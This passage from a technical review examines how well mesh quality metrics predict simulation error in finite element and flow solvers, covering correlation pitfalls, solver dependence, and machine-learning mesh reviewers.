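| Advection | Small edge | Largest | 0.0004 | 0.22 |
| Advection | Small edge | Root mean square | 0.10 | 0.018 |

Knupp's product tracks the error closely when elements stretch, but the condition number tracks it far better when the grid lines zigzag. Lowrie and colleagues concluded that Knupp's product fits best for every distortion except skew. Their table supports this for the largest error but has exceptions for the root-mean-square error. The last two rows above use the same mesh, equation and solution, and the better metric depends on which of these two errors is measured.

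They had hoped to find a universal metric, but they acknowledge that their results are encouraging only for a narrow class of problems. Their solutions were smooth, had no preferred direction and stayed close to zero at the boundary. The theory already favours regular elements for solutions like these.

Fattah and colleagues also tested one defect at a time, using a vortex that drifts across the grid. Their metric borrows from the solver's own arithmetic. It passes the grid coordinates through a smoothing filter similar to the solver's difference formulas and measures how far each node moves. A node that moves a long way is in a place where the grid changes too abruptly for the solver to follow. With the filter that most resembled the solver's formulas, the correlations with the solution error were:

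| Grid feature | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sudden change in spacing | 0.97 |
| Sudden change in grid direction | 0.95 |
| Non-uniform skew | 0.92 |
| Stretching | 0.91 |
| Uniform skew | 0.13 |

These are among the highest correlations in the literature, but a high correlation can accompany a small effect. Across the grids with non-uniform skew, the error changed by less than 2 percent, and the metric tracked that change closely. But suddenly doubling the spacing raised the error to about a hundred times that of a uniform grid. An engineer needs to know the size of the effect to decide which defects to repair, and r does not measure it.

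### Narrow ranges

The correlation for uniform skew is low because the metric and the error barely varied. Every line on these grids leans by the same amount, so the coordinates have no abrupt changes and the filter hardly moves the nodes. The metric stayed at around 10⁻¹¹, and the error varied by less than 3 percent.

This is an extreme case of range restriction, which weakens a correlation when the sample covers only a small part of the scale. Suppose that ten meshes, two at each score, have these errors:

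| Quality score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the first mesh (%) | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Error of the second mesh (%) | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The average score is 0.5 and the average error is 7. The squared deviations add up to 0.8 for the scores and 120 for the errors, and the products of the deviations add up to −8, so

r = −8 / √(0.8 × 120) = −0.82

Now keep only the four meshes that score 0.7 or more. The sums become 0.04, 20 and −0.4, and

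r = −0.4 / √(0.04 × 20) = −0.45

Nothing about the relationship has changed. Raising the score by 0.1 still lowers the expected error by one percentage point, and the meshes still scatter by two points on either side of the line. The scatter simply looms larger when the scores are close together. If the relationship is linear and the scatter is the same everywhere, reducing the standard deviation of the scores to a fraction k of its original value changes the correlation from r to

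r′ = k·r / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

In the example, cutting the spread to a tenth would leave a correlation of only −0.14.

Real meshing software can produce meshes with a very narrow range of quality scores. When Gao and colleagues tried a robust commercial generator, the highest and lowest minimum scaled Jacobian in the set differed by only 0.074, so they used random perturbation to spread the scores more widely. A wider spread raises the correlation, possibly well above what an engineer would see among the meshes available to them.

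Both correlations are valid, but the one over the full range is relevant to using the score as a gate, and the one within the top of the range to using it as a target. In the example, the second correlation is about half as large as the first, which readers cannot learn from a study that reports only the first.

Attene, Biasotti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmark of Polygon Quality Metrics for Polytopal Element Methods*, use range to explain their own results. They studied solvers that accept elements with any number of sides, including non-convex ones. They designed eight families of polygons, such as combs, stars and mazes, that steadily worsen as one parameter rises from 0 to 1, and took 20 steps in each family to get 160 polygons. They placed each polygon in the middle of a square, filled the rest with triangles, and solved Poisson's equation with the virtual element method, a relative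 of the finite element method. A second set used 100 random polygons.

Attene and colleagues call a correlation strong if its coefficient is above 0.7 in absolute value. On the designed polygons, several metrics correlated strongly with the error, including the smallest angle and the share of the polygon's area from which its whole interior is visible. The correlations were weaker on the random polygons, and Attene and colleagues attribute this to the smaller range of shapes. That is plausible, since random polygons seldom approach the extremes that the designed families reach. But they also use the smaller range to explain why the metrics correlated more strongly with each other on the random set, and a smaller range usually weakens correlations. The random polygons may be another kind of shape, for which the metrics mean something else.

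The benchmark's evidence on one metric, the ratio of shortest to longest edge, is hard to use. The results section lists it as strongly correlated with two measures of error, but the conclusion lists it among the metrics that seem to have little influence on performance. The benchmark's clearer finding is that the solver's error kept shrinking at close to the theoretical rate as the mesh became finer, even with very degenerate polygons.

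### Resolution

Resolution often affects error more than shape does, so a study that lets both vary may end up measuring the effect of resolution. Lowrie and colleagues found that distorting a mesh multiplies the error by some factor but doesn't change how fast the error falls as the mesh is refined. With their fourth-degree elements, halving the element size divides the error by about 16. A mesh distorted enough to multiply the error by ten would still give a smaller error than an undistorted mesh with elements twice the size. McDaniel similarly cautioned about the Kestrel result that a poor-quality mesh can still give a good answer if it has enough points.

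Resolution that varies independently of mesh quality adds scatter and hides a real correlation, while resolution that varies with quality can exaggerate a correlation or even create one. In Fattah and colleagues' test of sudden changes in spacing, the grid beyond the jump had cells up to twice as long as those before it. The extra error came partly from the jump and partly from having fewer points across the vortex afterwards. Both parts grew together, so the correlation of 0.97 partly reflects error from lower resolution, which the metric does not measure. Fattah and colleagues acknowledge this effect but do not separate it out.

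Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every mesh of an object the same number of elements. But when they repeated the experiment on a cube at six resolutions, the pattern of correlations varied from one resolution to the next, and they had no explanation for this. A correlation measured at one element count may therefore not hold at another, even for the same object and equation.

### Averages that hide the spread

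Gao and colleagues calculated correlations separately for each of their 22 objects and then averaged them. This is better than pooling all the meshes, which could make differences between objects look like effects of mesh quality. But averaging can hide disagreement between objects. If a metric has a correlation of 0.6 with the error on half the objects and −0.6 on the other half, the average is zero even though the metric is related to the error on every object. Gao and colleagues checked for this and found that the correlations with accuracy and stability varied little between objects.

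*A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes* (2026) reports a reversal like this. It compares six shape measures with the performance of an error estimator, a formula that calculates the likely error from the solver's output. For one measure, the correlation changed sign between a family of needles and a family of caps. The highest correlation for any measure on any mesh was 0.48. The paper measures how far the estimate departs from the true error rather than the error itself, so the result does not directly contradict the studies above. It does illustrate another weakness of r. When all but a few elements have the same shape, r depends almost entirely on where those few lie.

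Averaging within a mesh can make a metric look better than it is. Gu's doctoral thesis, *Grid-Quality Measures for Error Estimation and Solution-Adaptive Mesh Refinement in CFD* (2002), compared individual cells instead of whole meshes. Gu ran 36 simulations of flow through chambers with several inlets and measured the error in each cell against a solution on a much finer mesh. Ordinary geometric skewness and smoothness showed no relationship with the error. The test of skewness may have been weak, because average skewness stayed below about 0.2 in every group of cells that Gu plotted, so badly skewed cells were probably rare.

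The measures that worked best used the computed flow as well as the geometry, such as the angle through which the velocity turns across a cell and how abruptly the cell size changes in the direction of flow. The turning angle looks more reliable in group averages than it is for individual cells. When Gu grouped the cells by their error and plotted the average of each measure for every group, the curves for the turning angle rose almost steadily. For individual cells, its correlation with the error was 0.54 in the two-dimensional problem, which accounts for only 30 percent of the variation, and 0.73 and 0.79 in the three-dimensional ones. Some cells with an ideal turning angle still had large errors.

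Errors travel through the mesh, so a well-shaped cell can have an error that started in a bad cell upstream. A cell-by-cell correlation therefore tends to attribute errors to the wrong cells. Gu distinguishes the region where an error starts from the region where it becomes visible, and refining the mesh in both worked better than refining only where the error was large.

### Picking the best of many metrics

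With enough metrics to choose from, one of them will fit the data by luck. Suppose a researcher has seven meshes and 38 metrics that are all useless and unrelated to each other. For normally distributed data, each metric has a 3 percent chance of showing a correlation stronger than 0.8 in one direction or the other. The chance that at least one of the 38 does so is

1 − 0.97³⁸ ≈ 0.7

Gao and colleagues had hundreds of meshes per object, so luck on this scale cannot explain their strong correlations, but it could easily explain which average ranked first. Mean aspect Frobenius, a measure of how far the corners depart from those of a cube, ranked first for stability on all three problems, but its lead was too small to justify treating it as the single best measure of hexahedral quality. Lowrie and colleagues tested fewer metrics, but their five distortions, three equations and two measures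 of error still gave them many combinations in which to find a favourable result.

Choosing the metric before looking at the errors avoids the problem, because a correlation for one indicator derived in advance is better evidence than an equal correlation for the best of 38. *The role of mesh quality and mesh quality indicators* (2021) derives its indicator from the theory of the virtual element method. It combines the conditions that convergence proofs place on polygons into a single score between 0 and 1, where a mesh of equilateral triangles scores 1. Those conditions are not strictly necessary for convergence, but the score can still help predict the error before the solver runs. Sorgente, Biasotti and colleagues (2021), in *Polyhedral Mesh Quality Indicator for the Virtual Element Method*, extended the idea to three dimensions and reported a significant correlation with the solver's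 performance on meshes of widely varying shapes.

### The worst element or the average

Gao and colleagues advise mesh makers to concentrate on average quality once a mesh has no inverted elements. A recent experiment with triangles suggests otherwise. *Point Cloud Quality for Meshfree Methods* (2026) is mainly about solvers that need no mesh, but its finite element baseline test compares the aspect ratio of the worst triangle with the largest error in the solution to Poisson's equation. The linear correlation was rather weak, but Spearman's coefficient, which uses the meshes' ranks instead of their values, was 0.87. Kendall's coefficient, which is based on pairs of meshes, was 0.69. If there are no ties, this means that ranking meshes by their worst triangle put about 84 percent of pairs in the right order.

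The two experiments used different elements and meshes, and they also measured different kinds of error. Gao and colleagues measured errors that depend on the whole mesh, to which one bad element among thousands contributes little. The largest error at any point, however, can come from a single bad place. It therefore makes sense to match the summary of quality to the summary of error, and Lowrie and colleagues' reversal between the largest and the root-mean-square error is a further reason to do so. The choice between rank and linear correlation also matters, because Gao and colleagues and Attene and colleagues both used Pearson's coefficient, which understates a relationship that is consistent but curved.

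Other recent work suggests that moderate differences in triangle quality may not matter much for accuracy. *GA-VINO* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts how plates bend. The paper summarises a mesh's quality by the 5th percentile, the score that only the worst twentieth of the triangles fall below. The network's accuracy showed no systematic decline as this score fell. In a separate check against an exact solution, the ordinary finite element answer also remained stable over a broad range of quality.

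In some simulations, the worst element determines whether the solver can finish. *CORTET* (2026) describes a method for meshing a growing fetal brain, whose surface folds during the simulation. The solver advances in small time steps, and a single degenerate tetrahedron can stop it by turning inside out or by forcing the steps to become impossibly short. The relevant score is therefore the worst tetrahedron's, since a mesh with a good average score can still fail.

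## Why the same metric works for one solver and fails for another

The correlation between mesh quality and error depends on the metric, the equation, the numerical method and the output the engineer wants. Changing any one of these can weaken or reverse the correlation, even on the same meshes. Many of the conflicting experiments differed in several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. A few studies of flow simulation kept the meshes fixed and varied these factors.

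### Eight types of mesh, two equations

*Effects of Mesh Irregularities on Accuracy of Finite-Volume Discretization Schemes* (Diskin and Thomas, 2012) tested the finite volume method, the standard approach in flow simulation. The method divides the domain into small volumes and requires that whatever leaves one volume through a shared face enters the next. Diskin and Thomas solved two simple equations that model parts of a real flow. Poisson's equation represents the effects of viscosity. A convection equation, in which the flow only carries a quantity along, represents flow without viscosity.

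To know the error exactly, they used the method of manufactured solutions, in which the researcher picks the answer first and then works out which problem it solves. Poisson's equation sets the sum of the second derivatives of u equal to a source term f. Diskin and Thomas chose

u = sin(πx − 2πy)

Differentiating twice gives −π²u in the x direction and −4π²u in the y direction, so the source term has to be

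f = −5π² sin(πx − 2πy)

The solver receives f and the boundary values, and the researcher compares its answer with u at every node. This needs no finer reference mesh and works for almost any equation. But researchers usually pick smooth solutions, as Diskin and Thomas did, so the results may not carry over to shock waves.

They started with four patterns: squares, squares cut along parallel diagonals, squares cut along randomly chosen diagonals, and a random mixture of cut and uncut squares. They then made a second version of each by randomly moving its nodes by up to a quarter of the local spacing, for eight types in all. Angles in the perturbed triangles could approach 180 degrees. All eight types had the same number of unknowns at a given resolution, so resolution cannot explain the differences between them.

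The table gives the effect of halving the cell size. The viscous results are for a widely used scheme called Green-Gauss.

| Mesh | Truncation error, viscous | Discretization error, viscous | Discretization error, inviscid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular squares | Shrinks | Divided by 4 | Divided by 4 |
| Regular triangles | Shrinks | Divided by 4 | Divided by 8 |
| Irregular triangles | Does not shrink | Divided by 4 | Divided by 8 |
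| Perturbed quadrilaterals and mixed cells | Does not shrink | Divided by 4 | Divided by 2 |

For the viscous equation, the discretization errors were almost the same on all eight mesh types, so no metric could have predicted the differences between them. For the inviscid equation, the error depended on whether the mesh contained quadrilaterals, because the scheme reaches its full accuracy only on triangles. Perfect squares have the best possible scaled Jacobian, yet the error fell more slowly on them than on randomly damaged triangles.

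The viscous result also agrees with the theory of caps. On triangles, Green-Gauss is equivalent to the linear finite element method, and random perturbation produces scattered caps rather than the harmful long bands.

The insensitivity disappeared on meshes with cells up to 1,000 times as long as they were wide. Diskin and Thomas deliberately stretched these cells without regard to the solution, which varied a good deal along the cells' long direction. With Green-Gauss, perturbing the nodes now raised the viscous error about a hundredfold. A second scheme, which averages gradients fitted to neighbouring nodes, gave larger errors overall, and they were relatively small only on quadrilaterals, perturbed or not. An engineer using Green-Gauss on these meshes would want a metric that detects perturbed nodes, while one using the averaging scheme would first need to know whether the cells were triangles.

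### Large local errors that cancel

The truncation error, which Klopfer wanted to use to judge meshes, is the amount by which the exact solution fails to satisfy the solver's discrete equations. In the viscous test, it stopped shrinking on six of the eight types of mesh, even though the solver's answers kept improving at the normal rate.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Divide a line into cells of alternating width, w and 2w, and take u = x²/2, whose second derivative is 1 everywhere. A simple finite volume scheme computes the slope of u between neighbouring cell centres, subtracts the slope on the left of a cell from the slope on its right, and divides by the cell's width. The centres are all 1.5w apart, so the slopes always differ by 1.5w. The scheme's second derivative is therefore

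1.5w / w = 1.5 in a narrow cell, and 1.5w / 2w = 0.75 in a wide one

Both values differ from 1, however small w is. But the narrow cell has an excess of 0.5 over a width of w, and the wide cell has a shortfall of 0.25 over a width of 2w, so the two cancel exactly. This happens because neighbouring cells share a face, so an error in the slope there adds to one cell and subtracts the same amount from the other. When the solver runs, the errors in neighbouring cells differ by only 0.375w². For w = 0.01, that difference is less than 0.00004, and halving w divides it by four.

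Numerical analysts call this supra-convergence and have studied it for at least 50 years. Diskin and Thomas write the general relation as

L(discretization error) = −(truncation error)

where L is the solver's own system of equations. Finding the discretization error means solving that system, which adds up local errors from all over the mesh. If the local errors alternate in sign, they largely cancel. If they all have the same sign, they accumulate. The size of the truncation error alone does not determine which of these will happen.

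Truncation error can still be useful for deciding where to move nodes. *Application of r-Adaptation Techniques for Discretization Error Improvement in CFD* (Tyson, 2015) used it to move the nodes of structured meshes, whose cells lie in regular rows, towards where errors start. On several flows, including one with an oblique shock and one past a diamond-shaped aerofoil, this reduced the discretization error by up to a factor of ten without adding nodes. Truncation error can therefore guide improvements to a structured mesh and still be a poor way to compare irregular ones.

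### Accurate answers on ugly meshes

Christopher Roy, who supervised Tyson's thesis, had given the 2011 mesh quality workshop its clearest example of a misleading metric. He solved Burgers' equation on a mesh of perfect squares and on an adapted mesh of badly shaped cells. The equation is a simple model of a fluid in which fast parts catch up with slow ones and form a steep front. Nearly all the difficulty is at the front, so a uniform mesh puts most of its cells where there is little to resolve. Chawner concluded from this example alone that metrics based only on cell geometry are not good indicators of accuracy.

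The gain can be large on smoother problems too. For a fluid in a box with a sliding lid, *Residual-Based Isotropic and Anisotropic Mesh Adaptation for Computational Fluid Dynamics* reports errors 80 to 90 percent lower than on a uniform mesh with the same number of cells.

A mesh adapted to the solution can also be worse than the one it replaces. Early methods packed cells wherever pressure or density changed quickly, which made shock waves look sharper. Tyson cites studies in which this increased the error and even put shocks and similar features in the wrong place. Extra cells at a shock don't reduce error that has travelled there from upstream.

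Output-based adaptation starts from the number the engineer wants, such as the drag on a wing. If J is that number, its error is approximately

error in J ≈ Σ ψᵢ τᵢ

Here τᵢ is the local error that the solver introduces in cell i, and ψᵢ is how much a unit of error in that cell changes J. A program finds all the weights ψᵢ by solving one additional system of equations, called the adjoint problem, and then refines the cells where the product of τᵢ and ψᵢ is largest. A very badly shaped cell with a large τᵢ can stay as it is if its weight is close to zero. Fidkowski (2009) reviews the use of these methods both to estimate the error in outputs such as lift and drag and to find the cells responsible for it.

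Diskin and Thomas call output-based adaptation the most powerful method for improving accuracy, and note that it tends to produce "ugly" meshes. A geometric check on those meshes would reject many of the best ones. But like Huang's measure, the method needs a computed solution first, so it can't replace a check that runs before the solver.

The weights also depend on the output. Tyson cites two studies in which adapting a mesh to one output increased the error in another. Masters, Daniel and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Solver-Related Geometry and Meshing Issues*, explain that at many times the speed of sound, a mesh needs layers of cells lined up with the shock wave ahead of the vehicle to predict its heating accurately. Drag is less sensitive to the mesh, so a mesh that predicts drag well enough can still predict heating badly.

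Even within one simulation, the best mesh can differ from one equation to another. *Truncation Error Based Mesh Adaptation and its Application to Multi-Mesh CFD* uses a separate mesh for each of the mass, momentum and energy equations, and on some problems this gives a lower error than a single mesh.

### The drag prediction workshops

Between 2001 and 2006, a committee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics held three workshops where participants computed the drag of the same aircraft shapes. *Grid Quality and Resolution Issues from the Drag Prediction Workshop Series* (Mavriplis, Vassberg and colleagues, 2008) reports that the results remained widely scattered even though typical meshes grew from about 3 million points to as many as 40 million. Participants used many solvers, turbulence models and kinds of mesh, so the cause can't be identified from the scatter alone.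 The ideal experiment would run every mesh through one solver, or one mesh through every solver, but that was too much to ask of volunteers.

One comparison kept the solver fixed. Mavriplis computed the flow around a wing and fuselage on a family of meshes with 1 million to 72 million points, and the lift and drag converged steadily as the meshes became finer. On a mesh of 65 million points from outside the family, the same solver gave 10 percent less lift. Another team reproduced the drop with a second solver.

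At the 2011 workshop, David McDaniel called this dependence on the mesh "scary". The two meshes, which Chawner describes as extremely similar, were close in size but differed at the wing's blunt trailing edge. The larger mesh had cells stretched along the span there, while the smaller one had cells of roughly equal length in every direction. The smaller mesh would score better on most shape metrics at that edge. It isn't clear which answer was more accurate. Mavriplis and colleagues suggest that the stretched cells may have led the solver to underestimate how much of the flow separates from the wing, or that the smaller mesh used so many points at the trailing edge that it had too few elsewhere. Later studies that refined the mesh at the trailing edge with other solvers found little effect on drag.

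Engineers normally guard against a bad mesh by refining it and checking that the answer settles, but this check can fail too. For a simple wing, two families of meshes each gave results that fell on a straight line as the cells shrank, which is the expected pattern, yet the lines extrapolated to different values of lift. An engineer with only one family would have had no sign of the disagreement. The two might agree on much finer meshes, if one was still too coarse in some region, but nobody could run meshes fine enough to find out.

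Resolution depends partly on the solver. On the same tetrahedral mesh, a solver that stores its unknowns in the cells has five to six times as many as one that stores them at the nodes. The workshop's organisers had no settled rule for deciding when two such calculations had the same resolution, so even the same limit on the number of cells means a different resolution for different solvers.

### Accuracy, stability and convergence

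A flow solver usually starts from a guess and improves it over thousands of iterations. After each one it computes the residual, the amount by which the current values fail to satisfy its equations. The solver is stable if the values don't grow without bound, and it converges if the residual falls close to zero. A solver that converges on a coarse mesh can still give an inaccurate answer. Convergence under refinement is a separate property, in which the answer approaches the exact solution as the mesh cells shrink.

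The solver developers at the 2011 workshop agreed that mesh quality affected stability and convergence more directly than accuracy. Alan Mueller, who spoke for the developers of the commercial solver STAR-CCM+, said that lift and drag were essentially the same on imperfect meshes as on meshes cleaned up with considerable work. His team wanted metrics that would show when the solver was about to divide by zero. Chawner points out that lift and drag are totals over a whole surface, so local errors can average out. Mueller's observation may not hold for the pressure at a particular point.

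Masters and colleagues examined this with seven meshes of the same nozzle. They scored each mesh with vogcheck, a program from the developers of the flow solver Loci/Chem that checks for non-convex cells, abrupt changes in volume, badly angled faces and twisted faces. The ratings ran from "excellent" to "unusable". The mesh rated unusable had neighbouring cells whose volumes differed by a factor of more than 100,000, and it ran only with a numerical scheme that smears out the flow, so they left out its results. On the other six, air speed along the nozzle's centreline was similar, and better ratings generally went with a larger fall in the residual.

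Masters and colleagues call this a direct correlation, but it is based on six meshes and has exceptions. The mesh with the worst residual was rated "good". On one of the two "excellent" meshes, the solver couldn't start with the normal scheme and needed the smearing scheme for the first 1,000 iterations. Still, the overall pattern fits Gao and colleagues' finding that metrics track stability better than accuracy on some equations.

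A metric that predicts stability is useful, and poor convergence can also make the answer inaccurate if the engineer stops the solver too early. But a metric that engineers trust because it helps prevent crashes may not help predict which of two working meshes gives the more accurate answer.

### A metric for one solver and one kind of flow

Stephen Alter of NASA took the dependence on the solver as a starting point. Alter (2004), in *A Structured-Grid Quality Measure for Simulated Hypersonic Flows*, proposed a metric called GQ for the solver LAURA, which NASA uses to predict the heating of vehicles at hypersonic speeds:

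GQ = orthogonality × straightness / stretching

Orthogonality is 1 when the grid lines cross at right angles, and straightness is 1 when the lines leading away from the vehicle are straight. Stretching is the ratio between neighbouring spacings, which is 1 on a uniform mesh and larger on any other. A perfectly regular mesh has a GQ of 1, and practical meshes score between 0.6 and 0.8.

Alter tested GQ on a blunt cone in a Mach 10 flow, and it worked fairly well in two dimensions. The best mesh had a GQ of 0.794. Compared with that mesh, the heating differed by less than 3 percent at a GQ of 0.763, by up to 4.7 percent at 0.709, and by still more at 0.614.

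In three dimensions, Alter solved two versions of the flow equations on the same meshes. To save time, the thin-layer version leaves out some viscous terms that the full version keeps, assuming they are small. The table shows the largest difference in heating from the best mesh, which had a GQ of 0.727.

| Mesh | GQ | Thin-layer equations | Full equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately skewed | 0.696 | 24.7% | 3.2% |
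| Highly skewed | 0.660 | 20.9% | 3.9% |
| Stretched | 0.643 | 4.9% | 16.0% |

GQ ranks the three meshes correctly with the full equations but in exactly the wrong order with the thin-layer equations. The solver, vehicle, flow and meshes are the same in both columns, and only a few terms in the equations differ.

The missing terms explain the reversal for the skewed meshes. They are small only if the grid lines meet the surface at right angles, so leaving them out causes large errors on a skewed mesh. The full equations remove those errors except at the boundaries between mesh blocks, where LAURA computes the terms less accurately and the heating differed by as much as 50 percent. For the stretched mesh, Alter suspects that these terms are inaccurate when the spacing changes abruptly.

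The three-dimensional test is also weak because Alter had no experimental data for it and measured the other meshes against the one with the highest GQ, which assumes part of what the test should establish. That mesh has some independent support, since the heating computed on it changed by only 5.6 percent between the two sets of equations, against 15 to 35 percent for the others. Alter suggests that meshes with a GQ above 0.72 are acceptable, but only the highest-scoring mesh was in that range. The straightness factor is also questionable. Alter added it because orthogonality and stretching hardly distinguished the two skewed meshes, which looked very different. But their errors were similar, so the simpler score may have been right despite the visual difference.

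GQ was still useful in practice. By 2011, according to Chawner, Alter had criteria for it that gave him confidence before starting a simulation of supersonic flow over blunt bodies. He used GQ for one family of shapes and with thin-layer equations, where orthogonality matters most. Someone who applied his criteria to a different solver would lack the experience that made them meaningful.

### Changing the solver instead of the mesh

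In Alter's results, making a better mesh added less time than the alternative, solving better equations. The best mesh took 3 hours to make, about an hour more than the others, while the full equations took 32.5 hours to solve instead of 25. For complicated shapes that no program can mesh well, changing the solver may be the better choice.

In *Decoupling Simulation Accuracy from Mesh Quality*, Schneider, Hu and colleagues (2018) made the accuracy of the finite element method less dependent on mesh quality. Quadratic or cubic elements can follow a curved solution more closely than linear ones but have more unknowns, so Schneider and colleagues use them only where an element's shape is poor. They choose the degree before solving, from the mesh alone.

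They measure shape by σ, the radius of the largest circle or sphere that fits inside the element divided by its longest edge h. For an element of degree k, the bound on the error in the solution's values is proportional to h^(k+1)/σ². The rule picks the lowest degree k_E for which the element's bound is no more than B times that of a perfect element of average size:

h_E^(k_E + 1) / σ_E² ≤ B · ĥ^(k + 1) / σ̂²

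The subscript E marks the element. On the right, ĥ is the average edge length, σ̂ is the shape value of an equilateral triangle or regular tetrahedron, and k is the normal degree, usually 1. In *Black-Box Analysis*, a set of slides on the method, Schneider sets B to 3. If h_E is less than 1, each additional degree shrinks the left side, which can make up for a small σ_E.

Suppose the average edge and the triangle's longest edge are both 0.1. With k = 1 and B = 3, the rule becomes

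0.1^(k_E − 1) ≤ 3 (σ_E/σ̂)²

A right triangle with legs in the ratio 1 to 2 has a right-hand side of 1.05, so it can stay linear. At 1 to 3, the right-hand side is 0.63 and the triangle becomes quadratic. At 1 to 10, it is 0.08, which requires a cubic. On this mesh, the rule switches from linear to quadratic at about the point where Nordmark's gate would reject a triangle, but it keeps the triangle and uses more arithmetic on it.

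The program then raises the neighbours of each high-degree element to at least the same degree, because a linear neighbour would force the solution to be linear along their shared edge. Finally, it adds constraints so that elements of different degrees join without gaps.

Schneider and colleagues tested the rule on Poisson's equation with nearly 10,000 three-dimensional models, each with one carefully optimized mesh and one they had optimized much less. With the rule, the error, adjusted for element size, was stable across the collection, while with ordinary linear elements it varied and was noticeably worse on the poorer meshes. They also meshed 1,137 shapes with five different programs. The accuracy of linear elements depended heavily on which program made the mesh, but accuracy with the rule did not.

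This independence requires solving larger systems. On average, the rule doubled the number of unknowns on the optimized meshes and multiplied it by six on the others. Schneider's slides indicate that about 73 percent of the elements stayed linear in the optimized meshes, compared with 22 percent in the rest. The equation solver also needed more iterations on the poorer meshes, so shape still affected the running time. But optimizing a mesh often takes longer than solving on it, and skipping most of the optimization saved more time than the larger systems added. About 5,000 models went through meshing and simulation within a minute, compared with about 3,000 when the meshes were fully optimized.

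The rule covers only elliptic equations, which include those for steady heat conduction and elasticity but not waves or high-speed flow. It also relies on an upper bound that doesn't account for the direction in which the solution bends, so it adds unknowns to needle-shaped elements that were already accurate.

Other changes to the method have similar effects. *Overcoming Element Quality Dependence of Finite Elements with Adaptive Extended Stencil FEM* (Conley, Delaney and Jiao, 2015) replaces the usual functions on each element with ones fitted to nearby nodes by weighted least squares. On poor meshes, this also makes iterative equation solvers faster and more stable. *Preserving Superconvergence of Spectral Elements for Curved Domains* (2023) represents curved boundaries more accurately and processes the solution afterwards. In its test, this reduced the error significantly more than improving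 the mesh did, as long as no angle reached 179.999 degrees. A gate on angles would still be useful with that method, but almost every mesh would pass.

A proxy validated for one solver can therefore fail for another. Suppose a company has shown that Q predicts the error of its linear solver, and then adopts Schneider and colleagues' rule. The correlation largely disappears because the error no longer depends much on shape. If the company keeps its old threshold, its engineers will keep repairing meshes that would have worked without repair.

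A change in the other direction is more dangerous. A team that solves the full flow equations might find that skewed meshes cause little error and stop checking for them. If it later switches to the thin-layer equations to save time, the predicted heating could be wrong by 20 percent or more on meshes that pass every remaining check. The scores would not change, so the team would have to repeat the validation to discover the problem.

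## How closely automatic checks match expert reviewers

Few teams measure the discretization error of the meshes they use. More often, an experienced engineer looks at a mesh and passes it or sends it back. A program that reproduced those decisions would save a lot of work. Researchers test such programs by comparing their output with experts' verdicts. But experts overlook defects, disagree with each other, and sometimes all agree on something false, so their verdicts contain errors.

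### Finding the elements that engineers would rework

Sprave and Drescher (2021), in *Evaluating the Quality of Finite Element Meshes with Machine Learning*, used 317 meshes of car parts that experts at Mercedes-Benz had reviewed. The experts had marked 45,819 of the 1,667,719 elements (2.75 percent) as needing rework. Sprave and Drescher trained a machine-learning model to predict these marks from the quality metrics of each element and its neighbours. The neighbours matter because some defects, such as a sudden jump in size, don't show up in any metric calculated for a single element.

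The model flagged 77 percent of the elements that the experts had marked. This share is its recall. Its precision, the share of flags that matched an expert's mark, was only 34 percent. If both rates hold for the whole collection, they imply roughly these counts:

| | Experts marked | Experts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged | 35,300 | 68,500 |
| Model passed | 10,500 | 1,553,400 |

By these counts, the model agrees with the experts on 95.3 percent of elements. A program that passed every element would find no defects, yet its accuracy would be higher, at 97.25 percent, because it would make about 46,000 errors while the model makes 79,000. Accuracy gives missed defects and false alarms equal weight, and when defects are rare there are far more opportunities for false alarms.

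Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the model and the experts each flagged elements at their usual rate but chose them at random. For the counts above, pₑ is 0.914 and κ is about 0.45. The program that passes everything has a κ of 0.

Whether 34 percent precision is good enough depends on how the company uses the flags. An average mesh in the collection has about 5,300 elements, of which the experts marked 145. The model would flag about 330, 111 of them correctly. An engineer who inspected only the flagged elements would find three quarters of the defects by looking at 6 percent of the mesh. But if the flags triggered rework automatically, two thirds of the rework would be unnecessary, and the model would still miss more than 30 marked elements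 per mesh.

Precision also depends on how common defects are. If b is the share of elements that are defective, r the recall and f the share of good elements that the model wrongly flags, then

precision = r·b / ( r·b + f·(1 − b) )

The counts above give f = 4.2 percent. With r and f fixed, precision changes with b as follows:

| Defective elements | Precision |
|---|---|
| 20% | 82% |
| 2.75% | 34% |
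| 0.5% | 8% |

As a company improves its meshing software, a larger share of the flags will therefore be false, even though the model hasn't changed. Raising the threshold for a flag would restore some of the precision, but the model would then miss more of the remaining defects.

Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real defects that the experts didn't mark. Someone reviewing thousands of elements per part will overlook a few. Neighbouring elements also share nodes, so an engineer can often repair a defect by changing any of several elements, and which one gets marked is partly arbitrary. If the experts missed a fifth of all defective elements and the model flagged 77 percent of those too, about 8,800 of the apparent false alarms would be correct, and the model's true precision would be 42 percent instead of 34. Confirming this would require reviewing the disputed elements again.

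The harm a false flag does depends on who receives it. An experienced engineer can probably dismiss it quickly. A novice benefits more from having likely defects pointed out, but is also more likely to rework an element that was fine.

*Creating Machine-Learning-Friendly Training Data from Crash Simulation Data* (Zenne, Sprave and Stoll, 2023) later described a similar method for crash simulations. The method gathers metrics from the neighbourhood of each element, much as image-recognition networks gather information from neighbouring pixels. Element neighbourhoods are harder to handle because, unlike pixels, they have no regular layout.

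### Verdicts on whole meshes

Other researchers have trained models to judge a whole mesh at once. *Developing a new mesh quality evaluation method based on convolutional neural network* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a public collection of 10,240 meshes around a single aerofoil. Each mesh is labelled good or poor in three respects: whether its lines cross at right angles, whether cell sizes change smoothly, and whether there are enough cells near the surface. This gives eight classes of roughly equal size. The researchers first labelled the meshes by hand. Where the verdicts were inconsistent, they ran the simulation and compared the result with experimental data. A model's agreement with the labels is therefore hard to interpret, because some labels are based on human judgment and others on simulation results.

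*MQENet* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reached 82.67 percent accuracy on this collection. Guessing would score about 12.5 percent, so accuracy is much less misleading here than for the car parts. Many of the errors were partly right, such as recognising only one of a mesh's two defects. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to the labels, which treat the eight combinations as unrelated categories, and they plan to use three separate labels instead.

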